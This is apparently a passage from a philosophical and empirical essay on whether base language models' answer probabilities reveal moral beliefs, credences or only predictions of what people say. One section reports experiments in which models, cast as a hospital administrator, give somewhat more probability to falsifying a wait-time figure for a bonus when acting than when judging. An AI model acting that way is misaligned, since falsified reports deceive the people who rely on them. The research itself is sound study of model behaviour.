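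Five annotators had confirmed 80 of the pairs as moral. Depending on the model and the prompt, the better action scored at least 0.02 higher on 57 to 80 of these pairs. A fixed preference for "right" over "wrong" can't explain the gap, because the answer words are the same for both actions.

A researcher could do the same with the mother, comparing "Giving a dying mother the injection she asked for is morally" with "Giving a dying mother the injection she refused is morally". Suppose "wrong" gets 50% after the first phrase and 95% after the second, when the probabilities of "right" and "wrong" are rescaled to sum to 100%. The model is clearly using the information about consent, but this doesn't explain what the 50% means.

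One objection is that the models may be responding to good and bad in general. Liga and colleagues also wrote pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, such as inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip. In each model, they had picked the ten attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) that seemed to affect moral answers most distinctively. When the prompt included "morally", these heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on the other pairs (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. So a base model that gives "wrong" a probability of 50% in the mother's case may be combining the morality of helping her with how unwise it would be for someone who could go to prison.

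But the premise requires only that a model respond to meaning, not that it have a separate mechanism for morality, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether people have one. The models also had information about which standard was at stake. When the prompt continued "is a matter of", every model ranked the annotators' standard first of five for 81% to 92% of the prompts. In seven of the eight models with up to three billion parameters, interfering with this information at one layer weakened the preference for the morally better action, but only by 2% to 11%.

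Loaded words are a more serious problem. "Mocking" is an unpleasant word in almost any sentence, so a model could get that pair right from that word alone. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) raises the same concern about tests of models' internal activity and introduces 200 pairs in which the moral difference depends on several words together. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that models learn moral content from such combinations early in pretraining. The injection example is also fairly safe from this problem, since "asked for" and "refused" have little moral meaning on their own.

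### Whether it is stable across equivalent questions

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling a model's internal representation a belief, each of which can be met to some degree. The representation should be accurate on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. It should be coherent, so that the verdict on a sentence stays the same when the sentence is rephrased and reverses when it is negated. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output.

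The experiments on rewording showed that answer probabilities often fail the coherence standard. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) add that it would be arbitrary to choose one wording and call its probability the model's credence.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer the best defence. People's answers also depend on how a question is framed, and we still say that people have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder therefore treat a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects imperfectly. They asked nine post-trained models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three subjects: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For yes/no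 question $j$, they assume that

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{yes}_j) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z),$$

where $z$ is the model's degree of belief about the case, between 0 and 1, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. The lean of the question towards "yes" is $\alpha_j$, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly the answer depends on the belief.

Suppose one question has no lean, another triples the odds of "yes", and $\beta_j$ is 1 for both. A belief of 50% then gives "yes" a probability of 50% on the first question and 75% on the second, and a belief of 80% gives 80% and 92%. In each case, a single belief explains both answers even though they differ.

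Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models did much worse. They also tended to need a higher probability before acting when the same decision was presented as a bet.

So a model can give different answers to equivalent questions and still be usefully described as having a belief. Whether this holds for base models and moral questions is unknown, because the study used neither. The method also needs something to fix the scale of $z$. Smolin and Wilder assume that the probabilities a model states equal $z$ on average. With only yes/no answers, a researcher could add any constant $c$ to the log odds of every belief and adjust the leans to compensate:

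$$\alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z) = (\alpha_j - \beta_j c) + \beta_j \left(\operatorname{logit}(z) + c\right).$$

In the example, beliefs of 75% and 92% would fit the four answers as well as beliefs of 50% and 80% if the first question divided the odds of "yes" by three and the other had no lean. Yes/no answers can therefore show that a model gives "wrong" a higher probability in one case than in another, but not which case it gives a probability of 50%. A researcher could estimate the actual probabilities by assuming that the leans of opposite wordings cancel out, but would have to defend that assumption.

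### Whose attitude it expresses

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a base model has no attitudes of its own, and describes it as a simulator that can produce many characters without settling on one.

They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A human player picks an object at the start. When a model plays, the user can ask it to reveal the object, then regenerate that reply and sometimes get a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because the model never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues argue that, in the same way, a character can appear to have beliefs, but the simulator has none, and the base model has no "true authentic voice". On this view, an even split in the mother's case reflects the range of people who might be writing, as in the earlier example of the two forums.

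Herrmann and Levinstein reject the general argument that a system trained only to predict text can't have beliefs. What a system is trained to do doesn't determine how it does it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, not people with true beliefs, yet people track the truth in some areas because it helps. A language model may likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. Almost every character a model could imitate would say that Paris is in France, so it would be efficient to store that fact once, without tying it to any one character.

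This defence is much weaker for assisted dying. A model needs information about what a hospice chaplain and a campaigner each think to predict what they will say, but it doesn't need information about which of them is right. An anthropologist can likewise predict a society's judgments about forbidden foods without sharing them. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves point out that "believed by most Westerners" coincides with "true" on the settled claims that researchers use to test for beliefs. On contested moral claims, researchers have no agreed answers they could use to tell the two apart.

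A defender of the view that answer likelihoods show a model's moral beliefs could look for what stays the same in the model's answers whoever is speaking. Suppose a base model assigns refusing a probability of 90% when the chaplain is speaking and 30% when the campaigner is, but 99% and 95% if the mother has never asked to die. Both speakers' answers depend on consent, and this shared pattern is the best candidate for the model's own moral view. But the model would show the same pattern if it had only learned that people on both sides care about consent.

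Evidence from inside the model has a similar problem. Liga and colleagues found that, in each of 14 models, adding one particular pattern of activity shifted both moral and non-moral judgments. Pushing a model towards approving words would probably change its answer whichever speaker it was imitating, so the result doesn't show that the model has a view of its own.

The claim that a model has moral beliefs is more plausible after post-training, which *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as selecting and refining one character, the Assistant. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) draws on the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between playing a role and realising it. If a post-trained model has realised the Assistant's role, the Assistant's moral views may count as that model's beliefs, but this wouldn't make them the base model's beliefs.

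Even then, the model's weights may not determine a single belief. Smolin and Wilder had two post-trained models reason about the same case several times, stating a probability each time. About half of the variation in those probabilities came from differences in the reasoning the model wrote beforehand.

### Acting and judging

The answer also depends on whether the model has to act or to judge someone else's action. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by writing each scenario in two ways. In one scenario, Dana is an administrator at a hospital where emergency patients wait an average of 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. She can report 38 minutes, report 29, or ask for an extension. One version uses the second person ("You are Dana"), and the other uses the third person and asks which option is right.

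For the base version of Olmo 3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the probabilities of the option letters over eight orderings of the options. In the 359 scenarios where the letters held enough of the total probability, the model gave the rule-breaking option 0.041 more probability when acting than when judging. With that difference, an option with 30% in the judging version would have about 34% in the acting version, and the entropy of the split between that option and the rest would rise from 0.88 to 0.93 bits.

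More than half of this difference remained when Reblitz-Richardson replaced the incentive with mundane details. The model still gave the rule-breaking option 0.024 more when acting, and the incentive added the other 0.017. The incentive added 0.011 in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B and nothing in Llama 3.1 8B, so the incentive's effect isn't common to all base models.

The caution about plain-text prompts applies to this result too. With the incentive removed, an early post-trained version of Olmo 3 prompted in plain text gave the rule-breaking option 0.019 less probability when acting than when judging, but in its own chat format it gave that option 0.033 more. Plain text may well suit a base model better, since the model learned from it, but there is no other format in which to check the result.

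The judging version is the better guide to a moral verdict because its question is about what is right. In the acting version, a model that predicts Dana will report 29 minutes may only be predicting that people under pressure cheat. The argument for the acting version is that beliefs guide action, which is the reason for Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. But people often act against their moral beliefs, so a mismatch between the two versions doesn't show that the model lacks the belief.

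Neither version alone establishes a belief. In the judging version, a base model may still only be predicting what a narrator would say. The evidence would be stronger if, across many cases, details that changed the judgment also changed the action. Because the options in MoralChoice are actions, its entropy is closer to uncertainty about what someone would do than about what is right.

Post-training can change how closely a model's judgments and actions agree. With each model prompted in its own chat format, the incentive added 0.028 to the difference in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but only 0.001 in Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same base model. A post-trained model's consistency is therefore poor evidence about whether its base model had a belief.

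### Whether the size is a credence

The best reason to treat the probability as a credence is how a base model learns. Economists can elicit a person's credence by paying them according to a proper scoring rule, which gives an honest report the highest expected payoff. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody can pay a language model. But the pretraining loss is itself a proper scoring rule, so it is lowest when the model's probability matches the frequency in the text. Base models were also well calibrated on the factual questions that Nakkiran and colleagues used.

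However, the loss rewards an accurate probability that the next word is "wrong", not that assisting is wrong. Keeling and Street note that credences are about propositions rather than tokens, so a researcher needs a principle that connects them to output probabilities. They consider three such principles and reject them all.

Suppose a model gets the question "Is it permissible to help her?" and gives "Yes" 0.20, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.20, "Perhaps" 0.25 and unrelated text 0.25. The simple principle says that the credence is the probability of "Yes", or 20%, but this ignores "Sure". The additive principle includes it and gives 30%. By the same method, the credence that helping is not permissible is 20%, and the two add up to only 50%. The normalised principle rescales them:

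$$cr(X) = \frac{P(\text{yes words})}{P(\text{yes words}) + P(\text{no words})} = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.20} = 60\%.$$

Most studies of moral answers use this same rescaling. Keeling and Street object that it leaves out words such as "perhaps" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the question. In the example, it discards the answer that most clearly expresses uncertainty. Including such words doesn't solve the problem, because there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

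The probabilities also depend on the temperature setting. A 90/10 split at temperature 1 becomes 75/25 at temperature 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the training temperature, usually 1, as the least arbitrary choice. Researchers can easily do this when they read a base model's probabilities directly.

A defender can reply that, even without a perfect formula, the ratio of "yes" to "no" could be a rough sign of a credence, which a researcher can then check against the model's other answers, as Smolin and Wilder did. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough, and a base model might pass that test. But Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence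 inconclusive.

### Other states that produce an even split

Even when a person gives a 50/50 answer to the mother's case, it could reflect a credence of one half, ignorance, a belief that the options are equal in value, or an estimate that people are split.

A person with a credence of one half in "assisting is wrong" thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. If she knows the facts and has read the case correctly, she is morally uncertain.

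A person with no relevant information may give the same answer. If every bias was equally likely to begin with, the probability of heads is 50% both for a coin that has landed heads 10 times in 20 tosses and for one that nobody has tossed. One more head raises the probability to 52% for the first coin and 67% for the second. So a researcher can add a relevant argument to the mother's case and see how much the answer changes. A large change suggests that the even split was based on little information, provided irrelevant text doesn't change the answer as much.

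In a tie, as with the two identical banknotes, the person is sure that both options are permissible and equally good, so she would give both "assisting is wrong" and "refusing is wrong" a probability near zero. A forced choice between the two acts would not show this, so a researcher should also ask about each act separately. If a base model split evenly between the acts but gave each statement a probability of 10%, the even split would not be a 50% credence that assisting is wrong.

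Someone can be certain that the public is evenly divided on a moral question and also certain of her own answer. If she is asked about chaplains' views instead, her estimate should change, but her confidence in her own answer should not. Changing the group named in the question could therefore test whether a model's answer probabilities reflect an estimate of opinion or the model's own belief. This test is hard to apply to a base model, because naming a group can also change who seems to be writing the answer.

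### Moral categories inside base models

Researchers can avoid some problems with answer words by examining a model's internal activity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* did this for five moral foundations, including care. For each one, the researchers averaged a model's activity over about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for other scenarios. This gave them a direction in the model's activity, and they measured where human-labelled Reddit posts lay along it.

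All seven base models separated all five foundations from other content, though sometimes only slightly. The paper reports just that a post about a foundation scored higher than a comparison post more than 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The figures are also somewhat optimistic because they come from the layer where the separation was greatest. Adding a direction to a model's activity steadily shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire in 68 of 70 tests across base and post-trained models, so the directions affect what the models produce.

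These results support the claim that base models acquire moral categories from text alone, but not the claim that their verdicts are calibrated. In the mother's case, a model could represent both care and the sanctity of life without having any information about which should take priority.

Vocabulary may also explain part of what such studies find. Liga and colleagues examined features, which are patterns of activity that a separate program had extracted from a model, and selected those that distinguished moral from neutral prompts. In one model, the selected features' average activity on neutral prompts rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the prompts ended in "morally". The work on moral foundations is less open to this objection because it tested the directions on ordinary posts and included social conventions as a comparison. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026)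 describes earlier work in which a simple classifier detected moral content from the first layer of OLMo-2. A model has done little to combine words by that layer, so the classifier was probably detecting mainly vocabulary.

Post-training seems to change how models use moral information more than whether they have it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that moral content was detectable in Olmo 3 throughout pretraining and afterwards, while the mechanism behind refusals formed mostly in post-training. If a post-trained model assigns 95% probability to refusing in the mother's case, that figure may be little evidence of what its base model had learned.

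### What likelihoods can support

The table ranks the claims a researcher might make about a base model from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The text makes this verdict likely | The listed answers hold most of the probability, and the claim is limited to the exact prompt |
| The model responds to the moral content of the case | Small relevant changes move the answer the right way in several question forms, and by more than irrelevant changes do |
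| The model has information about which acts people condemn | Correct verdicts on new, clear cases, including some where no single word gives the answer away |
| The model has information about how people divide | A match with human vote shares on both clear and contested cases that an even split can't explain |
| The model has a moral view of its own | A verdict that persists across wordings and speakers, affects action as well as judgment, and isn't only a prediction of what people say |
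| The model is morally uncertain | A moral view of its own, settled facts, a justified scale from probability to credence, and tests that rule out ignorance, a tie and an estimate of public opinion |

Work by Liga and colleagues supports the claim that base models respond to moral content, and partly supports the claim that they have information about which acts people condemn. The evidence that base models have information about how people's opinions divide comes from economic questions, not moral dilemmas. Base-model likelihoods currently provide no good support for the two strongest claims.

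Likelihoods can still be good evidence that a model acquired moral knowledge before post-training, if "moral knowledge" means information about what people generally consider right and wrong. When a base model correctly labels an act wrong in a new case, the answer can't come from preference training, because the model hasn't had any. A wrong or evenly split answer is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing, because a base model can have information that it doesn't give when asked, as the earlier tests of answer letters and direct questions showed. For the same reason, a post-trained model that does better than its base version on clear moral cases may have learned only how to answer the question.

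In the injection example, the base model gave "wrong" a probability of 50% when the mother had asked for the injection and 95% when she had refused it. The 45-percentage-point difference is the evidence of moral knowledge, because a model that had learned nothing about the case could also produce the 50% on its own.
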